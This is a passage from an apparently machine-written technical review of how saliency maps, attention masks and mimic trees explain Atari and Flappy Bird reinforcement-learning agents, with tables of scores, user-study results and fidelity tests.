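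The other check applied the blur method to the same agent. In a Ms. Pac-Man frame, the choice of action changed most when the area near Pac-Man was blurred, where one head was attending. The value estimate changed most when the paths further ahead were blurred, where a different head was attending. The two methods work differently but roughly agreed, and the comparison suggested what each head was for. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) built this division into an agent called Mask-Attention A3C, which computes one mask for the policy and one for the value. The two masks marked different areas in Atari games, and scores improved when the policy had a mask.

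### Adding attention to a standard network

Mott and colleagues designed a new agent around attention. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, wanted to change a standard Atari network as little as possible. They put a small attention module between its convolutional layers and its fully connected layers, which increased the number of adjustable weights by 9%. The module ends with the function

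$$\text{SoftPlus}(x) = \ln(1 + e^x)$$

instead of a softmax. SoftPlus is always positive, but the weights do not have to add up to 1 and can be greater than 1. If the module's own parameters are all zero, it multiplies every feature by ln 2, or about 0.69, so the agent can learn to play almost exactly as if the module were not there. This may be why the module costs so little.

Nikulin and colleagues called this version Sparse FLS. They also built Dense FLS, whose convolutional layers look at smaller patches and so give sharper maps. For each version and game, they trained five agents and tested each one 8,192 times:

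| Game | Standard network | Sparse FLS | Dense FLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 |

Sparse FLS did not clearly lower scores. Its large lead in Space Invaders is unreliable because the standard deviation there was 13,230. Dense FLS did worse than the standard network in every game except Ms. Pac-Man.

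Part of that loss comes from summing the features over all locations, which Dense FLS had to do to fit in memory. When Nikulin and colleagues added the same step to Sparse FLS, its scores fell in all six games. They think summing loses the positions of objects such as the ball and paddle. Mott and colleagues' position codes are meant to prevent this, but Nikulin and colleagues did not try them.

The maps from Sparse FLS are coarse. The standard network's last convolutional layer has only 7 by 7 locations, and each depends on a patch of 36 by 36 pixels, or 18% of the frame. In Breakout, after the ball had broken through near the top of the screen, the map stayed bright there even when the ball moved elsewhere. Nikulin and colleagues suggest that the agent does not plan to dig a tunnel and just keeps hitting the same place. However, the patches are too large for the map to distinguish a tunnel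 from the bricks around it. The sharper maps from Dense FLS highlighted the end of a tunnel as soon as it was complete. In Seaquest, they highlighted the oxygen bar when it was nearly empty, just before the submarine rose for air.

Moving the module to an earlier layer, where the patches are smaller, did not hurt scores but made the maps less coherent. Nikulin and colleagues could not find a design with both the best scores and the clearest maps.

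In *Self-Supervised Attention-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Khetarpal and Precup (2021) added masks to an A2C agent and trained them only through the game's reward. Some agents did better than the same agent without a mask, and others did worse. Results improved when they trained the mask to pick out the parts of a frame needed to reconstruct it from another frame of the same game. This mask shows which features the agent receives at full strength, but it depends on the images and not on the agent's goals, so a moving object that has no effect on the score could be just as bright as a dangerous one.

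### Why a mark can land beside the object

The attention weights form a small grid, which a program has to enlarge to overlay it on the game screen. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, show that simply stretching the grid can put a mark beside the object that caused it.

The problem comes from overlapping windows. A convolutional layer whose kernel is 8 pixels wide and moves 4 pixels at a time produces 20 features across a frame 84 pixels wide. If features and pixels are numbered from zero, feature 9 covers pixels 36 to 43 and feature 10 covers pixels 40 to 47, so they share pixels 40 to 43.

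Stretching 20 features over 84 pixels gives each one a strip 4.2 pixels wide, so the strip for feature 10 runs from pixel 42 to just after pixel 46. Feature 10 responds to a ball covering pixels 40 and 41, but its strip begins just to the right of the ball. If the attention layer gives feature 10 a high weight, the viewer sees a bright mark next to the ball and may conclude that the agent is watching the empty space there.

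The ball is also inside the window of feature 9, whose strip does cover it. The windows also overlap vertically, so one ball can appear in four features. The attention layer may give a high weight to any one or several of them, which can produce a blurred or doubled mark.

Pham and Cangelosi give a general formula for the horizontal displacement:

$$D_x = mS\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + \frac{S-L}{W}}\right) + l_x\left(1 - \frac{S}{L}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \frac{S-L}{W}}\right)$$

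Here $m$ is the feature number, $L$ the kernel width, $S$ the stride (how far the kernel moves at each step), $W$ the width of the frame, and $l_x$ the object's distance from the left edge of the window. For the left edge of the ball in feature 10, $m = 10$ and $l_x = 0$, so $D_x = 40 \times (1 - 1.05) = -2$. The ball is two pixels to the left of where its mark begins.

A two-pixel error matters little for a wall of bricks but a lot for a small ball, and the errors grow with more layers. In the standard network's final 7 by 7 grid, the top left feature is computed from a patch centred 18 pixels from the top and left edges of the frame, but stretching the grid over the frame centres the feature's mark 6 pixels from those edges. A pixel in the middle of the frame contributes to 25 of the 49 features.

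Nikulin and colleagues had already avoided the displacement by drawing each weight over the whole patch its feature is computed from. The mark then always covers the object, but it also covers the rest of the patch, which makes the picture blurry.

### The Interpretable Feature Extractor

If the stride equals the kernel width, the windows do not overlap, and both parts of the formula become zero. Pham and Cangelosi based their Interpretable Feature Extractor (IFE) on this. Its first layer has 3 by 3 kernels that move three pixels at a time, and its second has 2 by 2 kernels that move two cells at a time. An 84 by 84 frame becomes a 14 by 14 grid, and each location in the grid covers a 6 by 6 square of pixels that no other location covers. The ball at pixels 40 and 41 falls in only one column of squares, although a ball across a boundary would still appear in two.

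A soft attention layer then computes a single mask with a softmax, and overlapping convolutions process the reweighted features. Pham and Cangelosi use these overlapping layers because non-overlapping windows make learning less efficient. They attribute this to a loss of "parameter sharing", though a non-overlapping layer still uses the same kernel at every location.

They trained versions of Rainbow, an improved DQN, on 57 Atari games for 50 million frames each:

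| Agent | Games | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57 | 139.8% | 922.4% |
| Attention with overlapping convolutions | 57 | 146.0% | 955.5% |
| Non-overlapping part of IFE only | 57 | 133.5% | 896.2% |
| IFE | 57 | 157.2% | 944.4% |
| IFE | 6 | 1,549.7% | 1,969.8% |
| Mott and colleagues | 6 | 1,513.4% | 1,796.6% |

The mean and median labels in the published table of results for 57 games must be swapped, because the mean could hardly be 140% if half the games had scored above 900%. With the labels corrected, IFE had the best median of the four versions and a mean slightly below that of attention with overlapping convolutions. Avoiding overlap before the mask therefore reduced scores little, if at all.

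The score comparison with Mott and colleagues' older agent covers only Pong, Space Invaders, Boxing, Ms. Pac-Man, Defender and Breakout, and leaves out the games where that agent failed badly. Over the full set, the older agent's published scores are still much higher than IFE's, with a median of 407.1% and a mean of 1,649.0%. However, it trained for longer (200 million frames, by Pham and Cangelosi's count), so neither comparison shows which design learns better.

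Pham and Cangelosi compared the masks from all 57 games by eye. They found IFE's masks clear and accurate in every game, while Mott and colleagues' maps were often displaced or hard to interpret, even in Boxing and Crazy Climber, where their agent played far better than people. The difference in sharpness is plausible given the geometry. But Pham and Cangelosi also report that IFE's masks were clear regardless of how well the agent scored, so a clear mask is not evidence that the agent understands the game.

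Pham and Cangelosi's transfer test has a similar problem. An agent trained on the game Krull still produced sensible masks in Hero, and vice versa. They take this as a sign that the masks are reliable in unfamiliar situations, but the attention layer may have learned to pick out objects in general, whether or not the agent has learned how to respond to them.

Like SSINet's, IFE's mask covers all four images in the frame stack at once, so a moving ball leaves a trail of bright marks.

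### When attention heads disagree

Pham and Cangelosi also criticize the older agent's attention heads as inconsistent. In one Space Invaders frame, one head's marks were above and to the left of the aliens, while another's were below and to the left. In River Raid, one head put its mark slightly to the left of a fuel tank, and another put several marks around the tank. The head that followed the player also had a different number in each game.

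The numbering of the heads doesn't matter, because Mott and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game and any head could take on any role. The conflicting marks on the same aliens do make the picture hard for a viewer to interpret. Overlapping windows could explain them, since two heads can pick different features whose windows both contain the same alien. The agent would then be using the same object twice, although the picture would suggest two different places.

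IFE avoids such conflicts by having only one mask, but this loses information. In Ms. Pac-Man, one attention head in Mott and colleagues' agent mainly affected the action and another mainly affected the value. A single mask would show both heads' areas as bright without distinguishing their roles.

### Objections and replies

The main argument for built-in attention is that the agent uses the weights in its computation. An attention weight of 0.64 means the agent multiplied the corresponding features by 0.64.

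However, explaining an existing agent this way requires training a new one. Nikulin and colleagues reply that developers can use their module from the start, since it does not lower scores. Pham and Cangelosi kept their changes small and showed that IFE also works in an A3C agent with an LSTM. Neither approach helps with an agent already in use, because a new agent with the same score may rely on different information. For example, Mott and colleagues blurred Ms. Pac-Man frames and found that the value estimate of their agent without attention depended mostly on the score display, while that of the attention agent depended on the paths ahead.

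The weights also apply to features, not pixels. In Mott and colleagues' agent, each location's features depend on a patch of about 36 by 36 pixels in the newest frame. The recurrent layer before the attention can pass information to neighbouring locations at every step, so a bright spot in empty space may contain information about a ball that was nearby a moment ago. Some of the "trip wires" could work this way. IFE's separate squares solve this problem for the mask if the attention layer comes before any overlapping convolution.

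Finally, the later layers may not use what the attention layer weights highly. A softmax discourages putting weight on useless locations, because that leaves less for the others, but Nikulin and colleagues' module doesn't limit the total weight. Later layers can also amplify features with low weights, and a location with a low weight can still contribute a lot if its features are large. In the four-location example, the sky has a weight of about 0.03, but if its first feature were 100 instead of 1, it would contribute about 3.2 to the sum, more than the bird's 2.6. Similar doubts underlie the wider debate about whether attention counts as explanation.

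Mott and colleagues acknowledge that their maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story", and their cut-off and blur tests partly address this for a few games. Pham and Cangelosi argue that training for reward pushes attention towards features that matter for the decision. They did not test this by changing the mask or the marked pixels and measuring the effect on the agent's actions.

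## The three explanations compared on Flappy Bird

Most of the evidence comes from separate studies with different games and agents. In 2021, Liu and colleagues compared a super-pixel picture, a saliency map and an attention mask for Flappy Bird, and concluded that all three highlighted the distance between the bird and the pipe. They mainly wanted to show the advantages of their own method, a tree that splits on properties of objects. They also asked 12 practitioners what they could recognise in the explanations and which they preferred.

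### The agent and the data

The agent was a DQN that followed Chen's design and took a random action on 1% of steps. As it played, Liu and colleagues saved 50,000 data points, each containing a frame, the action, the reward and the advantage of that action. They used 80% to train the mimic trees, 10% to adjust the trees' settings and 10% to test them.

The frames were colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers each. They were sharper than the black-and-white images of the 2018 study, but each data point had one frame instead of four. A mimic tree therefore could not work out the bird's speed, as an agent with Chen's frame stack could, so it cannot show speed to be important.

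The data for the 2021 trees also come almost entirely from skilled play. In 2018 the program started with random moves, which put the bird in many bad positions. A good player stays close to the gap, so the 2021 trees had fewer examples of a bird about to crash.

### Three pictures and one reading

The super-pixel picture marked the pixels on which a regression tree split, and the saliency map shaded important regions blue. Liu and colleagues cite the SSINet paper by Shi and colleagues for the attention mask, but they say the mask came from "the convolutional attention network", and they use almost the same words for the object-finding part of their own method. If they meant that part, the mask shows where the objects are, but not necessarily which ones the agent uses.

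Liu and colleagues compared the pictures by eye. They write that the three explanations "generally agree" that the distance between the bird and the pipe has the most influence. This fits the game, since a bird too close to a pipe is likely to hit it.

In 2018, Liu and colleagues had interpreted their super-pixels as showing "the importance of locating the bird" and had not mentioned distance. The change in interpretation may be justified, because the 2018 tree copied Q-values and the 2021 trees copied advantages. The bird's height could matter more for how well it is likely to do overall, while its distance from a pipe could matter more for the choice between flapping and waiting. But marks on the bird and the pipes fit both interpretations, so the pictures alone cannot show which is right.

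### What marked pixels can show about a distance

A picture can mark two objects, but it cannot show how the agent combines their positions. Let $b$ be the bird's row on the screen and $p$ the row where the upper pipe ends, both counted from the top. Two imaginary agents prefer flapping to waiting by these amounts:

$$F_A = 0.05\,(b-p) - 0.6, \qquad F_B = 0.05\,(b+p) - 4.6$$

Agent A uses the distance between the bird and the pipe. Agent B adds the two positions, so it favors flapping more as the pipe hangs lower, which is a bad way to play. With the bird at row 60 and the pipe's end at row 40, both agents favor flapping by 0.4.

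If a perturbation makes the bird appear four rows lower, both agents' preferences rise by 0.2. If the pipe appears four rows lower instead, A's preference falls by 0.2 and B's rises by 0.2. The blur method squares these changes, so both agents get the same saliency map, with the bird and the pipe equally bright. But if both objects move down ten rows, A's preference stays at 0.4 while B's rises to 1.4. A viewer who knows the game will probably conclude from the maps that both agents respond to the distance between the bird and the pipe, which is wrong for B.

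A tree that splits on pixels can represent a distance, but it needs a separate branch for each pipe height. If the upper pipe can end at eight different heights, the tree needs seven splits to distinguish them, then at least one split on the bird in each of the eight branches. That is at least 15 splits, compared with one for a tree that has the distance as an input. The stars for a single frame would still mark only a few pixels on the pipe and the bird.

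### A tree built on objects

Liu and colleagues therefore tried to give the tree variables such as distance directly. Their network divides the frame into three parts, roughly the background, the pipes and the bird, and describes each part with 16 numbers. A decoder redraws the image from these numbers. To find out what a number represents, they vary it from its lowest to its highest value, hold the others fixed, and see what changes in the redrawn images. One number changed the vertical distance between the bird and a pipe, and another changed the length of the left pipe. A search program then builds a tree that predicts advantages from the numbers. It tries whole sequences of splits instead of picking the best split at each step, and scores trees higher if they fit well with few leaves. The Flappy Bird tree had 62 leaves.

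One of the tree's top splits uses the distance variable, and the advantage of going down is larger when the bird is closer to the upper pipe. Liu and colleagues also set this variable to 0 in every example. The decoder generated the altered frames, the agent computed advantages for them, and the tree made new predictions without its splits on that variable. In their example, the predicted advantage of going down fell from 0.23 to 0.11. This is a more direct test than marking pixels, because it changes one property and runs the agent again.

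They call these relationships causal, which is too strong. The decoder's images may differ from real frames in ways that affect the agent. The network that produces the variables also receives the action and the reward, and so does the tree. In Flappy Bird, a reward of −1 means that the bird has crashed, which the agent cannot know when it chooses its action. The slides for the survey labelled the "bird" part of the frame "Bird and part of a pillar". The inclusion of the pillar may explain how one of the numbers for this part could represent a distance.

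Comparing the learned distance variable with the game's own value for the distance would be a stricter check than looking at redrawn images. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning using Capsules in Advanced Game Environments* (2018), a common Python version of the game can output the distance to the next pipe as a number, along with the bird's position and speed.

The 62 leaves are impressive for the accuracy they give, although other trees copied the agent's advantages more closely:

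| Tree | Splits on | Leaves | Mean absolute error in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | Pixels | 1,007 | 0.080 |
| M5, linear leaves | Pixels | 612 | 0.044 |
| Linear model tree, Gaussian mixture splits | Pixels | 303 | 0.091 |
| Linear model tree, variance splits | Pixels | 157 | 0.126 |
| Object-based tree | Object variables | 62 | 0.075 |

An average error of 0.075 is about a third of the 0.23 in the example above, so the tree's prediction for a single frame can be quite inaccurate.

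### The survey of 12 practitioners

Liu and colleagues interviewed 12 reinforcement learning practitioners from four universities, one at a time. Each first saw a short presentation on saliency maps, super-pixels and the object variables, without being told which method was the new one. The participants then chose from a list of five features the ones that each method had captured. They could choose more than one:

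| Feature | Saliency map | Super-pixels | Object variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between bird and pipe | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Location of the bird | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Location of the pipe | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Relative position of bird and pipes | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| Shape of the pipe | 2 | 0 | 12 |

Finally, they ranked the explanations:

| Explanation | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-based tree | 10 | 2 | 0 |
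| Saliency map | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Super-pixels | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Liu and colleagues say in their summary of the first table that all 12 participants recognised the meaning of the object variables, 7 recognised the features in the saliency map and 4 recognised those in the super-pixels. They blame the lower numbers on saliency maps that are inconsistent between frames and on complicated tree paths.

No single row of the table contains 12, 7 and 4. The 12 matches the rows for distance, relative position and shape. The 7 matches the rows for relative position and the bird's location, and the 4 matches only the row for the bird's location. In that row, the object variables and the saliency map each got 7 votes.

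Liu and colleagues saw distance in the pictures themselves, but only 5 of the 12 practitioners chose it for the saliency map and 3 for the super-pixels. Some may have chosen "relative position" instead, which means nearly the same thing. It got 7 votes for the saliency map and none for the super-pixels. Most participants took the super-pixels to mark where things are, which is closer to the 2018 reading than to the 2021 one.

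### Problems with the survey

The recognition questions were not equally hard. For the object variables, participants looked at rows of redrawn images in which one thing changed at a time, and said what was changing. This shows that people understand the variables, but the task did not involve the agent's decision. For the other two methods, participants had to work out what information the marks on a frame represented, and nobody knows the correct answer.

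The rankings have a different weakness. The slide for the final question described the super-pixel tree as having "over 1000 nodes" and the object-based tree as having "less than 100 nodes". Participants who preferred the object-based tree gave its smaller size as one of their reasons, so they may partly have been repeating the slide. (The slide seems to count only leaves. With its splits included, a tree with 62 leaves has 123 nodes.)

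The figure of 1,007 leaves also puts super-pixels at a disadvantage. It comes from the CART tree, whereas the 2018 method put linear models in the leaves. The two linear model trees in the 2021 comparison also split on pixels, and had 157 and 303 leaves. These trees are more complex than their leaf counts imply, because every leaf has a weight for each of the 49,152 inputs. The tree with 157 leaves therefore has about 7.7 million weights, and its error was the largest in the table above. Still, practitioners might have ranked super-pixels differently if they had been told 157 leaves instead of 1,007.

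To explain one frame, a reader only has to follow one path through the tree. If both trees were perfectly balanced, a path would have about ten splits in the tree with 1,007 leaves and about six in the tree with 62. Ten splits on single pixels are still hard to understand, but more because of the pixels than because of the size of the tree.

With 12 participants, the difference between 7 and 4 could easily be chance. The rankings are clearer. All 12 participants ranked super-pixels last. If people had no preference between the object-based tree and the saliency map, a split of at least 10 to 2 in either direction would occur only about 4% of the time. So these practitioners did like the object-based tree, at least as the slides presented it.

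The attention mask appears in the figure but not in the survey, so the study has no evidence on how people read masks. The study also had no control. A 2020 user study that Saulières describes used a plain display of what the action did to the game and the score as its control, and compared it with object saliency maps, reward decomposition, and both together. Liu and colleagues were also testing their own method. They didn't tell participants which method was theirs, which helps limit bias, but they wrote the slides and chose which tree would represent super-pixels.

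### Later user studies

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that people's preferences, which a ranking records, are not enough to show that an explanation works. They recommend testing what people can do with the explanation, such as predicting the agent's next action, picking its goal from a list, or saying what would have to change for it to act differently.

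Predicting the next action would be a poor test in Flappy Bird. In the code project described earlier, a bird that keeps its height flaps about once every 19 frames, so a person who always answers "wait" is right about 95% of the time. It would be more useful to show participants a frame in which the agent waits and ask whether it would still wait if the pipe ended ten rows higher. Someone who has learned from a picture how the agent uses distance should do better than someone who has seen only the game.

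The closest recent test used Ms. Pac-Man. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained DQN agents with four different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 people a game state with an explanation and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four explanations, and rated how well they had understood each explanation on a scale from 1 to 5:

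| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected future rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Text describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the saliency map didn't help. For each of the four goals, the most popular answer with the saliency map was wrong. When the agent's goal was to lose a life, for example, 37 of 100 answers said it was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a goal differ from those the network relies on. People were also overconfident. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only 24% of those 188 were correct.

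The ratings are a reason to be cautious about the 2021 survey. People felt they understood the text about the next action almost as well as the video, but they identified the right goal nearly twice as often with the video. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between such ratings and accuracy, and say that two earlier studies of agents trained with different rewards had similar results.

The test put SARFA at a disadvantage, since SARFA explains one action rather than a long-term goal. The text explanation of the next action has the same limitation and also did badly, so the pictures are not the only problem. Some participants said the task or the explanations confused them. The researchers were again testing their own work, since Towers had helped develop the two explanations that scored highest.

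Other researchers have continued to fit trees to learned features. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) turns each frame of an Atari game into 16 numbers and fits a decision tree that copies the agent's actions. In one task of the user study, participants see a game state and the tree, and work out which action the agent would take. In the other, they watch clips of the agent and of its copy, and rate how much they trust each.

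In the first task, people have to use the explanation, which the 2021 survey did not require. But a person can follow the tree perfectly and still get the agent's action wrong if the tree imitates the agent poorly. The 16 numbers also come from a convolutional network that does not separate objects, so a rule about one of them has no obvious meaning in the game. Qian and colleagues use a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to put the rules into words. Its description could be easier to read than the tree but still be wrong about what the rule does.

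## Scoring the maps against the network and against human gaze

User studies cannot check a saliency map against the agent's network, so in 2022 Huber and colleagues tested these maps by computation alone. They scrambled the agent's network to see whether its maps changed, and they gradually restored hidden frames to see whether the pixels a map ranked highest affected the agent most. To their knowledge, they were the first to compare the fidelity of saliency maps for game-playing agents in this way.

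### The agents and the methods

The benchmark used the four DQNs on which Huber and colleagues tested LIME. The Breakout and Space Invaders agents played very well, but the Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man agents played badly.

The five methods were LIME, the blur method, SARFA, occlusion sensitivity and RISE. Occlusion sensitivity slides a small square of one colour across the frame and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls. RISE covers random parts of the frame many times and gives a pixel a high score if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

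All five methods have settings that someone must choose, such as the size of the square. Researchers often adjust these until the maps look reasonable, which favours convincing maps over faithful ones. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations on ten frames and kept the best setting for each method that took no more than three seconds per map:

| Method | Main setting | Seconds per map |
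|---|---|---|
| RISE | 1,000 random masks | 1.54 |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb regions | 1,000 altered frames | 1.71 |
| LIME, SLIC regions | 2,000 altered frames | 2.08 |
| Blur | Circles of radius 3 | 2.62 |
| LIME, Quickshift regions | 1,500 altered frames | 2.75 |
| Occlusion | Black squares, 2 by 2 pixels | 2.80 |
| SARFA | Black circles of radius 2 | 3.00 |

The three-second time limit restricted some methods more than others. SARFA's combined tuning score rose from 1.46 to 7.03 with circles of radius 1, but it then took 12.05 seconds. The benchmark therefore compares how well the methods perform within the limit rather than their best possible performance.

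### Scrambling the network

A map that explains a network should change when the network does. Adebayo and colleagues had turned this idea into a test for image classifiers in 2018. For the Atari agents, it goes as follows:

1. Make a saliency map for the trained agent.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and make a new map of the same frame.
3. Scramble the layer before it as well, make another map, and continue until the whole network is random.
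4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original. High similarity counts against the method.

Huber and colleagues compared pairs of maps for 1,000 frames per game, using three measures of similarity. The measures compare the ranking of the pixels, local structure, and edges. As a check, they applied the measures to pairs of random maps and got average similarities between 0.01 and 0.04.

Most of the methods passed. The main exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer turns the network's features into Q-values. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference, but scoring only the chosen action instead of all the actions made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

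A short calculation shows why the scoring matters. Let $\Delta h$ be the change in the last hidden layer when a patch is blurred, and $W$ the output weights. The blur method's score is then

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|W \Delta h\right\|^2$$

If the weights in $W$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and there are $n$ actions, the average score is $\tfrac{1}{2}n\sigma^2\|\Delta h\|^2$, which depends on the size of the change in the hidden layer but not on its direction. Suppose blurring the ball causes a change of size 2 and blurring a brick causes one of size 0.5. With random output weights, the ball still scores 16 times as high on average, although the network can no longer play the game. The signed change in a single Q-value also depends on the direction, so random weights can reverse its sign.

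LIME did well on two of the measures and badly on edges. The poor edge score is probably not a real failure, because the segmentation algorithm draws the same regions whatever the weights are, so every LIME map of a frame has edges in the same places.

A method can pass this test and still produce useless maps. A program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass because its map would change whenever the weights did, but the maps would be noise. Huber and colleagues use the test only to identify methods that do not work at all.

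### Restoring the frame pixel by pixel

The other test is the insertion test, which Zuo and colleagues later used for VisionMask. Huber and colleagues start with a frame fully covered by a filler, such as black. They restore 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, from most to least salient on the map, and record the network's output for the chosen action after each step. A larger area under the curve of these outputs means a better map.

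Suppose a Flappy Bird agent gives flapping a Q-value of 2.0 on the full frame and 0.4 on an all-black one. Two maps of the frame produce these Q-values:

| Pixels restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Map B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Dividing by 2.0 puts the curves on a common scale, so Map A's values become 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. The area under the curve is the sum of each segment's average height times its width, or 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.85 + 0.925 + 0.975) = 0.81. Map B's area is 0.53, so Map A is better.

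Huber and colleagues left out the deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first, because it closely resembles how these methods make their maps.

They ran the insertion test on 1,000 frames per game, once with black as the filler and once with random noise. They also ran it separately for Q-values and advantages, with a different definition of advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

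An action's advantage here is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of all actions. Subtracting the highest Q-value instead would always give the chosen action an advantage of 0 on the full frame. With Q-values of 2.1 for flapping and 2.0 for waiting, the average is 2.05, so flapping has an advantage of 0.05.

The results for Ms. Pac-Man include two extra tests, of occlusion with grey squares and SARFA with blurring:

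| Method | Q-value, black filler | Advantage, black filler | Q-value, noise filler | Advantage, noise filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 2.83 | 0.64 | 0.46 | −0.43 |
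| LIME, Quickshift | 2.49 | 0.94 | 0.67 | −0.44 |
| LIME, SLIC | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

With black filler, occlusion was best for Q-values and SARFA for advantages. The same was true in Frostbite. In Space Invaders, SARFA was again best for advantages, but LIME with SLIC regions had the best Q-value score, 1.11 compared with 1.01 for occlusion.

The Ms. Pac-Man maps show the difference between the two outputs. All methods except SARFA frequently highlighted the score display. The score is a good clue to how the game is going, so it can affect the Q-values of every action, but a player does not need it to choose a direction.

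LIME did best in Breakout. Its Q-value scores with black filler were between 5.80 and 7.48, while no other method scored above 3.39. With SLIC regions, it came first or second on all four versions of the test. But results varied most in this game. The standard deviation for LIME's score of 7.48 was 9.6, so LIME may do badly on a particular frame even though it has the best average.

### What a high insertion score can mean

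A map that restored the full Q-value at the first step and kept it there would have an area of about 1. Occlusion's area of 3.08 in Ms. Pac-Man means the partly hidden frames averaged about three times the Q-value of the real ones. Even a random map scored 2.13 in Breakout. The test is meant to give high scores to maps that restore the Q-value quickly, but maps can also score high by producing frames that the agent overrates.

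Occlusion's lead could come partly from how it treats harmful objects. If hiding a ghost raises the Q-value, an occlusion map ranks the ghost last, so most of the insertion test uses frames without ghosts. The blur method squares its scores, so it ranks an influential ghost near the top. Its map would then get a lower insertion score, even though it may be just as accurate about what affects the agent.

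The filler has an even larger effect. Occlusion with black squares did very well when the filler was black, but worse than a random map when it was noise. Grey squares gave the opposite result. A map's score depends largely on how similar the filler used to make it is to the test's filler. SARFA with blurring also did much better with noise than with black, even though blurring is meant to avoid this dependence on a colour. When the filler was noise and the output was the advantage, no method in the main comparison beat a random map in Frostbite or Space Invaders.

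Scores from different studies can therefore conflict. SARFA had the best advantage score in Ms. Pac-Man with black filler, but it scored far below RISE in the same game in the 2025 VisionMask study. That study used a different agent, the game's background as filler, and action probabilities as the output.

Partly restored frames, like masked frames, are unfamiliar to the agent. In Flappy Bird, the first few steps might show only the tip of a beak and a corner of a pipe on an otherwise empty screen. The network still returns two Q-values, but it wasn't trained on such frames, so there is no reason to trust them. Noise is worse because it covers the screen with thousands of specks that look like fragments of objects.

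*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, describes two partial remedies from research on image classifiers. One is to remove the highlighted features and retrain the network, so that the altered images are no longer unfamiliar. In that test, several explanation methods did little better than random rankings. However, the retrained network may rely on different features from the original, as in Shi and colleagues' test with new agents. The other remedy, ROAD, fills the gaps with plausible values. For a game, this could mean replacing a pipe with background, although the agent may never have seen a bird with no pipes at that point either.

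Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can show in general which part of the screen mattered most. Each measures something narrower. SARFA with black circles, for example, shows which objects' presence affected the choice of action in Ms. Pac-Man. Huber and colleagues advise researchers to decide on their question first, then choose a method and settings that suit it.

### Comparing the maps with human gaze

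A second approach compares the agent's map with where people look. The usual data set is Atari-HEAD, which records players' actions and eye movements over 44 hours of play in 16 Atari games. The games advanced almost frame by frame instead of at normal speed, which gave players time to look properly and choose their moves.

Nikulin and colleagues used these recordings to score the maps from their built-in attention module. One of their measures, normalised scanpath saliency (NSS), rescales a map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where the player looked. If a player looked at three points with rescaled values of 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5, the NSS is 1.0. A map unrelated to gaze scores about 0.

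Players often look at the same part of the screen, so a map can score well by always marking that part. Shuffled AUC corrects for this by measuring how well the map separates the points where the player looked in this frame from points where players looked in other frames. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

| Game | Sparse FLS, NSS | Dense FLS, NSS | Sparse FLS, shuffled AUC | Dense FLS, shuffled AUC |
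|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.510 | 1.385 | 0.530 | 0.698 |
| Enduro | 1.588 | 0.629 | 0.530 | 0.579 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.631 | −0.136 | 0.520 | 0.610 |
| Seaquest | 0.556 | 0.797 | 0.453 | 0.693 |
| Space Invaders | 1.664 | −0.230 | 0.656 | 0.419 |

Nikulin and colleagues found no clear winner among these and three other designs. They say all the models did better than random, but Dense FLS has a negative NSS in two games, and each version scores below 0.5 on shuffled AUC in one. In Enduro, Sparse FLS seems to match human gaze closely by NSS, but its shuffled AUC is barely above chance. Much of the match probably comes from people and the agent both favouring the same stretch of road throughout the game.

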